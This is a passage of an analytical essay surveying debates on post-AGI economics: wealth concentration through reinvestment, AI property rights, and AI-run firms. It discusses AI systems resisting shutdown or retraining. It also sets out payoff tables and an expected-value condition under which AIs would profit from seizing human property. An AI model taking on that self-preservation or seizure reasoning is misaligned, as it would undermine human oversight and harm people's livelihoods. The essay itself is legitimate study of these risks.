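Some evidence suggests that owners' money already supports demand. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, judged that high share prices had so far supported American spending more than building AI infrastructure had, though he thought AI-driven spending was fragile. *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models how owners' money supports investment. In the model, AI moves income to owners, who save more of it, and their savings pay for a rapid build-up of capital. But the boom lasts only while investors expect it to last.

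An economy can also shrink because people save too little. In a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas describes, young workers' savings pay for new capital. When software lasts longer, their wages eventually fall, so they save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8%, then settles 4.2% below where it started. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

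None of these slumps would protect people who have lost their wages. When the economy on Imas's island collapses for lack of customers, the machines stand idle and the workers have nothing to eat. If investment prevents the collapse, more than half of output goes into new capital, and output can grow without the workers getting any of it. The economist Anton Korinek argues that an economy needs no human demand at all.

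Rushkoff (2025), in *When AIs become consumers*, suggests that technology companies will sell to AI agents, which will earn digital currency for their work and spend it on energy, memory and processing power. Such sales don't fully replace human customers, because the power an agent uses on a job is an intermediate good and the agent's wages come from a company that needs customers of its own. Somebody still has to want the final product, unless the agents build up wealth and invest it.

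Imas would rather give people capital than rely on firms needing them as customers. He favours a public fund that pays everyone dividends from shares they cannot sell, so that nobody loses both their job and their stake.

### Work that people want from people

Wages may not disappear. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people want things from other people because they are people. He expects cheap AI art to make human art more valuable, and he doubts that anyone will impress a lover with flawless goods from a robot. He also notes that agriculture employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1% now, and that the work that replaced it paid far better. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because machines couldn't do most of the new jobs. If machines can do the next ones too, Thompson's case rests on people's preference for other people.

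Imas calls the jobs that depend on this preference the relational sector, and he thinks it could include much more than artists and performers. Machines might do all of a doctor's paperwork and most of the diagnosis, but if patients will pay extra to hear the result from a person, the doctor still has a job. Horses had no such protection when engines arrived, because people wanted transport and didn't care whether a horse provided it.

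Imas and his colleagues tested the preference with real money. They offered people an art print and told some of them that a person had made it and others that AI had. When only one copy existed, people would pay much more for the human version. When they heard there were 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human print but the same for the AI print. Buyers apparently wanted a connection with the artist, which mass production weakens. But art is an easy case, since people have always cared who made it. Imas says economists still don't know how much people would pay to keep a human involved in most services.

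Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, accepts that the preference exists but doubts it will support a large share of the economy. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who expects people to get their fill of horses, yurts and yogurt and then spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects AI to add new products in the same way, though he says it could go either way.

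Another difficulty, raised by Patel, is that people want human baristas but machines have no use for them, so money that people spend on machine-made goods need not come back to them as wages. Suppose people receive $100 from shares and spend half of any income on one another's services. The first $50 becomes wages, half of that is spent on services and becomes wages again, and so on, until total wages come to $100. If people spend only a tenth of their income on one another, wages come to about $11. Without any income from shares or benefits, people could still cut one another's hair, but they couldn't pay for anything the machines make.

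## The case that competition shifts wealth to whoever reinvests most

Christiano's faithful company pays its shareholders, who can spend or reinvest the money as they like. A dollar spent on a holiday doesn't buy another robot, so an owner who never takes holidays has a little more capital the next year and earns more on it, which widens the lead. If that goes on long enough, the owner who consumes least will hold nearly everything, without breaking any law.

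### How fast the human share falls

An owner's wealth grows at the return on capital times the share of that return they reinvest. If capital earns 20% a year and people reinvest 80% of that, their wealth grows by 16% a year. A self-owned firm has no human owner whose consumption it must pay for, so it could reinvest everything and grow by 20% a year.

Let *R*ₕ and *r*ₕ be the return and reinvestment rate of human owners, and *R*ₐ and *r*ₐ those of self-owned firms run by AI. The gap between the two growth rates is

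*g* = *R*ₐ*r*ₐ − *R*ₕ*r*ₕ

If people start with a share *h*₀ of all wealth, their share after *t* years is

*h*₀ / (*h*₀ + (1 − *h*₀) × *e*^(*gt*))

Suppose people start with 99%. With a gap of four percentage points, they still hold 93% after 50 years and 64% after 100. Their share reaches one half after about 115 years and 1% after 230. (The formula compounds returns continuously. If owners collect them once a year, the halfway point comes after 136 years.)

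In this extreme case of relative disempowerment, human wealth has grown about a hundred-million-fold by year 115. A family that started with $10,000 has nearly $1 trillion, though that would buy no more land than the original $10,000 did if land prices had risen just as fast.

The table shows how the halfway point moves. People start with 99% in every row, and the self-owned firms reinvest everything.

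| People's return | People's reinvestment rate | Firms' return | Gap (points) | Years until people hold half | Growth of human wealth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 20% | 1 | 460 | about 10³⁸-fold |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 115 | 96 million-fold |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 10 | 46 | 99-fold |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 20 | 23 | none |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 1 | 460 | 96 million-fold |
| 20% | 80% | 25% | 9 | 51 | about 3,500-fold |

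When everyone earns the same return, the size of that return affects how soon people lose their majority, but not how rich they are when they do. Losing it takes four times as long at a 5% return as at 20%.

Unequal returns can matter more than consumption. If the firms earn 25% while people earn 20%, people lose ground even if they reinvest all their earnings. Conversely, people who earned 25% and reinvested 80% of it would keep pace with firms that earned 20% and consumed nothing.

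### The most patient household

Economists had a version of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1928, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would eventually divide into thrifty people who have all they want and everyone else, who live at subsistence level. The economist Takashi Hayashi describes how this follows from the standard model of saving. If the interest rate stays constant and households differ in patience, some households' wealth shrinks towards nothing while others' grows without limit.

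Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this claim for an economy in which the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. Suppose one household will postpone consumption for a return of 3% a year, and all the others need 5%. While capital earns more than 5%, everyone saves. The new capital pushes the return down, and once the return drops below 5%, the impatient households start spending their savings. The patient one keeps saving until the return reaches 3%, by which time it owns all the capital.

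The other households in Becker's model still have their wages, but in an economy that doesn't need workers, the same theorem implies they would have nothing.

Later economists have found conditions under which the most patient households don't end up owning all the capital. If people become less patient as they get richer, several households can keep some. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) adds newcomers who arrive with no wealth. In its model, public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can shift the economy to a state where less patient people own capital too. Neither exception is very reassuring when firms are run by AI, because a firm instructed to reinvest everything won't reinvest a smaller share as it grows, and newcomers without wages have nothing to save.

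Markets might also reward owners for being right about the future. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley studied who survives when traders disagree about what will happen. They assumed complete markets, in which people can insure against or bet on any event, and an economy whose total output stays within fixed bounds. Their later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), gives each trader in a simple version a survival index:

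log *β* − Σₛ *p*ₛ × log(*p*ₛ / *q*ₛ)

Here *β* is the trader's discount factor, which is close to 1 for patient people. The sum measures how far the trader's beliefs *q*ₛ are from the true probabilities *p*ₛ. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes next to nothing, regardless of how willing they are to take risks.

Suppose each year has a 50% chance of a boom. A person who knows this and has a discount factor of 0.96 consumes about 4% of her wealth a year under the simplest preferences, as people do in the 115-year example. She has the same survival index as an owner who consumes practically nothing but thinks the chance of a boom is 64%. So people could make up for their spending by judging the future better than AI does, though relying on that would be unwise.

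The result can fail when markets are incomplete. If overoptimistic traders bid up the price of an asset, people with accurate beliefs may sensibly save less and, as a result, lose their wealth to the optimists.

It can also fail in a growing economy, which is a more serious problem here. Suppose two owners both earn 20% a year. The first discounts the future at 4% a year, and each 1% rise in her consumption makes a further dollar worth 1% less to her. Her best plan is for her consumption to grow 16% a year. The second discounts at only 2%, but each 1% rise in his consumption makes a further dollar worth 1.5% less to him, so his best plan is growth of 12%. The more patient owner falls behind because he expects to be so rich later that he sees little point in consuming less now.

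How much an owner reinvests therefore matters more than how patient the owner is. Blume and Easley also discuss traders who follow fixed rules instead of preferences. If a trader has the highest savings rate and bets that match the true probabilities, and nobody else's rule performs equally well, that trader eventually controls all the wealth. This result is probably the closest to the case of a self-owned firm.

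### Hammers and hands

In Becker's model the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, but the 115-year example keeps it at 20% throughout. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain why AI might stop the return from falling.

Trammell and Patel start with the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more, and the growth in inequality corrects itself. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

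Robots that can do everything hands can do would remove this correction. An additional machine would no longer need an additional worker, so its return wouldn't have to fall, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

That income would be very unevenly divided. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75 once all income came from capital.

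But about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, and a cheap house in Kansas City wouldn't help a robot factory produce more. Company shares would gain more value, but the Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably well over 0.9, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everybody then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

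They expect the rich to keep saving more than others and earning higher returns on their savings. Some of the fastest-growing firms are private, so only founders, early employees and large investors can buy in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, partly because more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge and small investors can't afford to investigate. Extreme inequality would keep more firms private, because few would bother to list on a stock exchange to raise "everyone else's nickels".

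This is the table's case of unequal returns, applied to rich and poor people. Public policy might narrow the difference in returns. Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that if only large investors can invest in the best firms, a state fund could be an efficient way to pool and manage small owners' money.

Today, new fortunes also reduce the share of wealth held by old ones, because founders who start with little can end up owning much of what they build. That source of turnover would disappear if the founders were AI systems that somebody already owned. Families could still lose a fortune by spending it, but without wages they could hardly rebuild it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect wealth to accumulate in trusts and foundations whose own rules limit how fast they spend.

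Their main remedy is a steep global tax on capital. They also mention a minimum spending rate, like the 5% of assets that American foundations generally have to spend each year. In the 115-year example, making every owner spend 4% of its wealth a year would close the gap. But a firm could easily evade the rule by counting as spending any research that makes it more productive.

### Machines that go out of date

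The economist Brian Albrecht agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100%. He argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital can grow without limit only if each additional machine earns enough to cover depreciation and reward savers for waiting, however many machines already exist.

The same progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year. If savers also want a 3% return, capital has to earn 33% a year forever. If it ever earns less than that, perhaps because land runs short, accumulation stops. Capital might then receive 70% or 80% of all income, which would be an enormous change but would leave something for workers.

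Obsolescence may be a smaller obstacle than this suggests. A chip that has lost its resale value can still do as many calculations as before, and the money set aside to replace it buys a better one. But Albrecht is right that a permanently high return is a strong assumption, and the hundred-million-fold growth in the example depends on it.

Albrecht's objection gives less reason to think humans would keep ownership. Becker's economy also stops growing, and the most patient household still ends up with all the capital. Albrecht assumes all savers are equally impatient, so he doesn't address what happens when they differ. If one owner needs no reward for waiting, it will require a return of only 30% instead of 33%, and will keep building machines after everybody else has stopped.

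Albrecht also warns against taxing capital while people still work. Savers would respond by building fewer machines, and wages would fall. The easier it is to build and move machines, the more of the tax would fall on workers.

### Why the top savers would be human

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, calling it "basic math". He objects to premises they leave unstated, including that property rights would survive and, above all, that the owners would still be people. If wealth goes to whoever saves most and invests best, he sees no reason why the winners should be somebody's heirs, since an AI system instructed to maximize its returns would do better. He finds it funny that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts but not AIs.

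This seems to me the most damaging reply, because it uses their own argument.

 A trust that spends slowly still spends, and a self-owned firm need not.

Mowshowitz thinks AIs would end up with all the capital if the law let them own any, and would find it very difficult to do business if it didn't. The second claim is less convincing, because employees buy and sell for companies without owning what they trade, and AI systems could do the same for human owners.

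The example also assumes that self-owned firms start with 1% of all wealth. If they started with nothing, they would still have nothing after 115 years, however thrifty they were. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge explains where the first 1% might come from. To keep everything, human owners would have to capture all the value that independent AI agents create. They would need to know what each agent could afford to pay for capital, which is nearly impossible in new industries, so some of the gains would stay with the agents, who could invest them.

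If people lose 1% of their wealth in each round of investment, they have about half left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that established owners today keep less than half of the value in new sectors, and at that rate the human share would fall below 1% in seven rounds. Diversifying through index funds wouldn't prevent this, because they mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth happens in new ones.

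But the owners who gain at the expense of established ones today are other people, so their success is weak evidence of how much wealth would leak to AIs. One commenter on the essay points out that AI agents who really worked for their owners would hand the gains over. Wealth would leak only if agents kept money for themselves or people set them up to do so. Millidge also expects most people to live much better during this period, even as their share of the economy shrinks.

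### What it costs to keep human values

In the same exchange about the production web, Christiano anticipated the argument that investment must converge to 100% because anyone who invests less gets outcompeted, and Critch replied "Yep!" Critch thinks owners whose only plan for their resources is to acquire more tend to beat owners who want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children.

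Christiano answered that preserving human values would slow growth very little, citing a thought experiment by Shulman in which two civilizations race to settle the galaxies. One wants to fill them with happy people, and the other only wants to spread. The first can spread almost as fast as the second if it waits to create happy people until there is nothing left to claim. Its probes only need to carry some extra instructions, which Shulman guessed might slow them by a trillionth, or a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the first civilization would not have time to fall far behind.

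In the 115-year example, people don't have to wait billions of years before they eat. They start with 99 units of wealth and consume about 4 in the first year, and their consumption then grows by 16% a year, as fast as their wealth. At a 20% return, paying for all that future consumption takes all 99 units, so they have no wealth left for competing.

If their consumption instead grows by 10% a year, they can pay for all of it by setting aside about 40 units at the start, and they can reinvest everything the other 59 units earn. Their share of all wealth never falls below 98%. After 115 years they consume almost 100,000 times as much as they did at the beginning.

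The human share therefore shrinks towards zero only if people's consumption keeps up with their wealth. That may not happen, since the rich have historically saved a larger fraction of their income than the poor. But consuming a falling fraction of one's growing wealth for centuries takes discipline. Hanson told Shulman that the patient strategy needs a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person who has it. Human owners could likewise leave the saving to a fund with fixed instructions, provided the fund kept to them.

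Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when he expected short-sighted owners who wanted only power to pull ahead quickly. Their advantage would come less from saving than from higher returns, for example because their boards had stopped checking what the AI was doing. More careful owners could not protect themselves by saving more. If they earned 20% a year and the reckless owners earned 25%, careful owners who started with 99% of all wealth and consumed nothing would still lose their majority after 92 years.

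Christiano thought competition over saving would do the most obvious harm through a space race with insecure property rights or a war between blocs that save at different rates. Critch also worried about war. In a war, a bloc that had invested more in factories and less in its people's comfort could take the larger share without waiting a century for compound growth.

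## The dispute over whether human property rights would hold

Owners can compound their wealth for a century only if everyone else keeps treating it as theirs. Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, considers this perhaps the most neglected point in the debate about AI. If AIs outcompete people at all work, people have only what existing laws, contracts and property rights guarantee them. Shares that have risen a thousandfold are worthless if AIs ignore them, and a government can't pay everyone an income out of taxes that AIs refuse to pay. Patel concludes that AIs need their own reasons to obey the law.

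### Why nobody seizes Alaska

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property. Assadi argues that an AI with savings would have something to lose in a revolt and a reason to leave other owners alone.

Everything in Alaska except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win if Alaska fought back. They hold back partly because other Americans care about Alaskans. Assadi thinks a bigger reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they have stop working and investing. He cites the collapse of the Soviet economy after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories, though Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time.

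He expects AIs to reason the same way about people. They wouldn't have to like people, fear them or need their work, so people could live entirely off what they own. Secure property is what game theorists call a focal point, an arrangement everyone keeps to because they expect everyone else to.

Alaska is a fairly easy case, though. Split among all other Americans, its $1 trillion comes to about $3,000 each, and few people would put their own house at risk for that. Alaskans also work, and AIs might see a clear difference between owners who work and owners who don't.

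In episode 48 of AXRP, his AI safety podcast, Daniel Filan objected that AIs could take everything from people, who would produce nothing, and spare anyone still useful. Assadi replied that an AI that is useful today will become obsolete. Once better models replace it, it will live on its savings without producing anything, as those people did, so it shouldn't want a rule that lets others take property from unproductive owners.

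Filan then imagined that the best AIs do 60% of the work and will never become obsolete. Assadi thought these AIs would still have to worry about the AIs doing the other 40%, which might strike or demand higher pay. But the best AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option that human conquerors never had. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck their own data centres first. He also thought small models might always suit simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the winners would have to build new small models.

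Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI overtakes everyone, because it would have no other owners to worry about. He puts the chance of runaway software improvement that could produce such an AI at 5–10%. The argument also fails if many AIs coordinate so well that they act as one. He doubts they will, because even perfectly rational parties hide information from one another and struggle to commit themselves to future actions.

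### Trade instead of war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar proposal by a different route. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has good reason to stop anyone who might try. Salib and Goldstein call any such attempt to disable the other side permanently an attack, and they give each outcome a value:

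| | People get | AIs get |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Only people attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only AIs attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side stays peaceful, attacking yields 5,000 and staying peaceful yields 3,000. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 and staying peaceful yields nothing. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. A treaty wouldn't solve this, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

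Courts can enforce smaller bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who takes the vaccine but doesn't provide the computing time gets a payoff of 5 and the seller gets nothing, so nobody trades and each side keeps 1. If a court penalizes cheats, cheating yields only 2, while an honest trade yields 3 for each side. The two sides can also trade again the next day, but an attack would end the trading. After 1,667 honest trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than an attack could yield.

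This assumes that gains in the distant future count as much as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more rounds, but with enough discounting no number of rounds suffices. If each round is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth

3 / *d*

which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, the players can discount the future by up to about 20% a year. With one trade a month, they can discount it by only about 0.7% a year. The same limit applies to the chance that trade ends for some other reason, for example because people no longer have anything AIs want.

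Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side still has to trust the other, because a side that expects an attack should attack too. Salib and Goldstein suggest that giving AIs rights would signal that people intend to cooperate. The larger the gains from trade, the less trust peace requires. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough.

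Their evidence includes a randomized trial in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. That result may support Assadi's argument more than theirs, since the participants had a stake in the region's companies but weren't selling their labor.

### When people have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein concede that their protection fails if AIs stop wanting anything from people. AIs might trade for people's land or computers, but only until the AIs had bought them. After that, people would need valuable work to offer.

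Salib and Goldstein think human property rights might hold even if AIs are better than people at every job. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its chips for something more valuable. But people need energy to live, so an AI that is short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark" than to employ them.

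Assadi's argument doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't rely on human work. He also expects property rights to change which AIs companies build. A company whose AIs could keep their wages would recover its training costs only if they chose to give it some of the money, so it would have a commercial reason to build AIs that wanted to. Filan asked why anyone would pay to train an AI that could keep its earnings, and suggested that the proposal might amount to a pause in AI development. Assadi answered that it would do so only if AIs were hard to align. He doesn't think the first AIs will be hard to align, but he expects the values of later generations to drift, and people would then need property rights for protection.

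In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends partly on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. Such an advantage is a reason to expect people to earn wages, but Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AIs that reinvest more could still lawfully end up with most of the wealth. Proposals to give AIs property rights would at best prevent absolute disempowerment, and they might speed up relative disempowerment by giving AIs the initial holdings they need.

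### Writing on an index card

Critics of this approach think property depends on power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, compares human property claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says property hasn't historically survived changes this large. Mowshowitz quotes both in his reply to Trammell and Patel.

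Jan Kulveit calls faith in human labour the first level of "cope" and faith in private property the second. In Mowshowitz's account of Kulveit's argument, people's share of capital and their capacity for useful violence would both fall to zero. Their threats would stop working, and they would then lose control of the state that enforces their property claims. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit complains that economists let the numbers change but leave the structure of society more or less as it is.

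Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't really answer Assadi, who agrees that a superintelligence with no rivals could ignore everybody's claims. Mowshowitz, who has a better answer, accepts that AIs might want secure property but thinks they could agree to respect one another's property and take only people's. He says groups that lost their power but still held a large part of the wealth have often had it taken from them.

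Commenters on *On Owning Galaxies* had a similar disagreement. One wrote that nearly all ownership rests on power and a hidden threat of violence. Another cited the economists Harold Demsetz and Mancur Olson, who saw property as a way to escape constant fighting. Both views can be right, but a group that can't fight has little to offer the others in return for peace.

An AI might also respect property because its makers trained it to. One commenter expected AI companies to keep telling their systems to serve users and obey the law, and thought officials and rich investors would have little reason to change that. Another replied that the people controlling such a system would more naturally divide the wealth equally among themselves than among shareholders, many of whom would be outsiders. In that case other people would seize the property, and giving AIs property rights wouldn't prevent it.

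### When seizure pays

Most of this disagreement comes down to a comparison. Let *G* be what an AI gains by joining in a seizure of human property, *p* the chance that the precedent later turns on that AI, and *L* what it would then lose. Seizure pays if

*G* > *p* × *L*

Suppose people hold a fraction *h* of all wealth, and AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. An AI with a fraction *a* of all AI-owned wealth gains *a* × *h* of all wealth. But the seizure sets a precedent, and there is a probability *p* that the AI will later lose everything it owns in the same way, including what it gained. That would be a loss of *a*, so seizure increases the AI's expected wealth if *h* is greater than *p*.

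The table applies this to the earlier example in which people start with 99% of all wealth and lose their majority after 115 years.

| People's share of all wealth | Year in the example | Increase in each AI's wealth | Seizure pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 115 | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 170 | 11% | 10% |
| 1% | 230 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 288 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

As people's share of wealth shrinks, AIs have less to gain from taking their property. The danger is probably greatest when AIs could already win a fight and people still own a great deal. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's view, which is that he expects AIs to take human property if people don't lose it fast enough by other means.

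The damage a seizure would do to the economy also protects small owners. If taking the last 1% of wealth from people destroyed 5% of all wealth, the takers would end up poorer, even if the precedent were never used against anyone else.

But a small group of AIs might keep everything it seized. If AIs with a tenth of AI-owned wealth took the 1% of all wealth that people still owned, each would become about 10% richer. Leaving aside any damage the seizure caused, it would pay as long as *p* was below about 9%, instead of 1%.

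The value of *p*, the chance an AI sees that a rule against idle owners will someday be applied to it, depends mainly on what lesson other AIs draw from taking people's property. Suppose people own 1% of all property. If the AI puts *p* at 30%, it should leave people's property alone. If the rule covers only humans and the AI sees a 0.1% chance that it will ever extend to AIs, taking the property is worth ten times the risk.

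Mowshowitz's agreement would be easy to describe, since an AI doesn't become human when it goes out of date. Young workers could vote to confiscate pensioners' savings, but they expect to be old themselves one day and have parents they care about. AIs have neither reason for restraint, so they might be held back only by the difficulty of organizing a seizure.

Assadi doubts that AIs would see themselves as one side and people as the other. Most ways of dividing the world into groups don't lead to war, and he expects AIs to develop gradually inside firms and institutions that also include people. An AI might then have more in common with its human business partners than with a rival AI. The distinction would also be less clear if people could run digital copies of their own minds. But he concedes that if a clearly separate and much more powerful society of AIs arrived suddenly, it would be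 more likely to take people's property. He thinks denying AIs any rights would deepen that division by giving them a shared grievance.

Nobody can measure *p* for AIs that don't yet exist. But the condition does show that the optimistic case is strongest when many AIs compete, they are unsure of their own future, and people own so little that the AIs would leave them alone.

### Losing property without a seizure

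People could also lose their property under laws that everyone obeys. Suppose a retired woman owns a small house on land that a data-centre operator would rent for $50,000 a year. At a 5% return, the land is worth $1 million. The government then introduces a permanent tax of 80% of the land's rental value. She owes $40,000 a year even if she has no income, and a buyer will now pay only $200,000 for the land. If she can't pay the tax, she has to sell at that price.

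The tax applies to AI owners as well, but a firm that runs servers on its land can pay it from the servers' earnings. Other AIs therefore have less reason to fear the precedent, and collecting the tax doesn't require a war. Assadi's argument about Alaska concerns the loss of everything at once, so it gives less reason to think humans would be safe from a tax like this.

Salib and Goldstein observe that few governments tax foreign residents or foreign companies ruinously, even though these foreigners often can't vote, because such taxes would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. People who produce nothing would have no such benefits to offer. They would need political power to protect their property instead, and Mowshowitz doubts voters would keep that power once they had no economic or military importance.

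However, Mowshowitz thinks that people with neither wages nor capital would die without some redistribution, but that a very small tax on such a rich economy could support everyone comfortably. So people would depend on a government strong enough to tax AIs but unwilling to tax human owners out of their homes.

Inflation takes wealth from anyone who holds cash or a fixed pension. At 7% a year, money loses half its value in about ten years. Shares offer some protection, but a company can dilute them by issuing new ones. If it gives its AI managers new shares equal to 5% of the total each year, the original owners hold only about half the company after 14 years. (If it sells the new shares at a fair price, the old owners lose votes but not value.)

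Even owners who keep their shares may not have much control over their companies. Millidge, whose essay on capital ownership describes how wealth could pass to AIs, argues that managers know far more about a company than its investors do, especially when those investors hold shares in hundreds of firms. He expects this gap to widen when AIs run companies in industries people barely understand, so that people lose practical control well before they lose ownership. He thinks their political power may last longer, partly because welfare states have been growing. He wants to prevent the creation of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently, which is almost the opposite of Assadi's remedy.

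One reader of Millidge's essay thought that powerful AIs that disliked capitalism would probably get rid of it, and that many people would also want to change it if a few people owned everything. Another expected armies and police forces, whose job is to defend the existing system, to build the most dangerous AIs. A third argued that peaceful disempowerment might not be bad if people came to see AIs as people too. Another reader replied, "can I have all your stuff?"

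Fraud is a more ordinary danger. The writer Tomas Bjartur, quoted by a commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, points out that people are easy to scam and that anyone who owned a galaxy would be a very attractive target. An AI adviser could protect the owner, but the owner would have to know that the adviser was honest. Bad advice may be harder to stop than theft, because the owner agrees to every transaction and may never learn what a better adviser would have said.

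A second adviser helps only if it makes different mistakes. If each of two advisers misses one bad deal in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only one in a hundred. If they are copies of the same model, they may both miss the same one in ten. Owners could also avoid most decisions by putting their shares in a fund that pays dividends and can't sell them, as Imas suggests. Somebody would still have to check that the fund paid what it owed.

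## How well AI agents run firms today, and forecasts of firms without people

Kulveit, Christiano, Patel and Assadi disagree about what would happen to people once AI systems could run firms without human managers, but they all take that ability more or less for granted. During 2026 several companies gave AI agents real money and businesses to run, so we can now check how close agents are to running firms on their own.

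### One manager, many copies

Patel describes such a firm in detail in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to the fact that it is software. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally supervise 200,000 employees, so by Patel's count the company has 30,000 middle managers. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all of them, review every code change and answer every customer. Patel thinks this would also get rid of managers who put their own interests ahead of Google's.

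A human chief executive relies on filtered reports and dashboards, but Patel's central AI would send out specialized copies and later absorb everything they had learned. The copies could also exchange their internal representations instead of writing memos. Because copying engineers would cost so little, a firm could spend heavily on the few decisions that matter most. Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on computing for its chief executive alone.

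Good firms could also be copied. Patel takes this point from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. An investor can't start a hundred companies with Elon Musk in charge of each, but could easily do so with an AI Musk. The market could then select among whole firms much faster than it does now.

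The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to avoid the cost of arranging everything through the market, so firms should grow as coordination inside them gets cheaper, and one might take over the entire economy. Patel expects firms to become much larger but doubts that a single one would win, because a planner inside a giant firm needs an outside measure of whether its plans work, which profit and loss provide. But profits from selling to other automated firms would provide that measure as well as profits from selling to people, so it would keep firms efficient but wouldn't ensure that they are useful to anyone.

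Patel is optimistic about coordination inside AI firms because copying removes conflicts of interest there. But like Millidge, he expects AI managers to know far more than shareholders, which would worsen the conflict of interest between the firm and its owners. He says he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

### Forecasts with dates

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview covered by Fortune (2024) that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on when the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked in May 2025 when a billion-dollar company with one human employee would exist, and he answered "2026", according to the financial news site Benzinga. Fortune (2026) reported in May 2026 that founders were still chasing that goal, and less than a month of the year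 now remains.

Even a clear success would be weak evidence for firms without people, because a valuation reflects investors' hopes and the one remaining employee would presumably be in charge. The boom in new American businesses is also weak evidence. Fortune cites more than 440,000 business applications a month, over 90% above the pre-pandemic rate, but those figures date from 2022, when AI agents could hardly have been responsible.

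*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the first corporations with no human workers in 2032. These firms are mostly gimmicks and not very successful, and their human boards come close to managing them. Automated management then spreads quickly, but many firms keep people for physical work until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. Several businesses operating in 2026 already resemble those imagined first firms in some ways, and they have not been very successful either.

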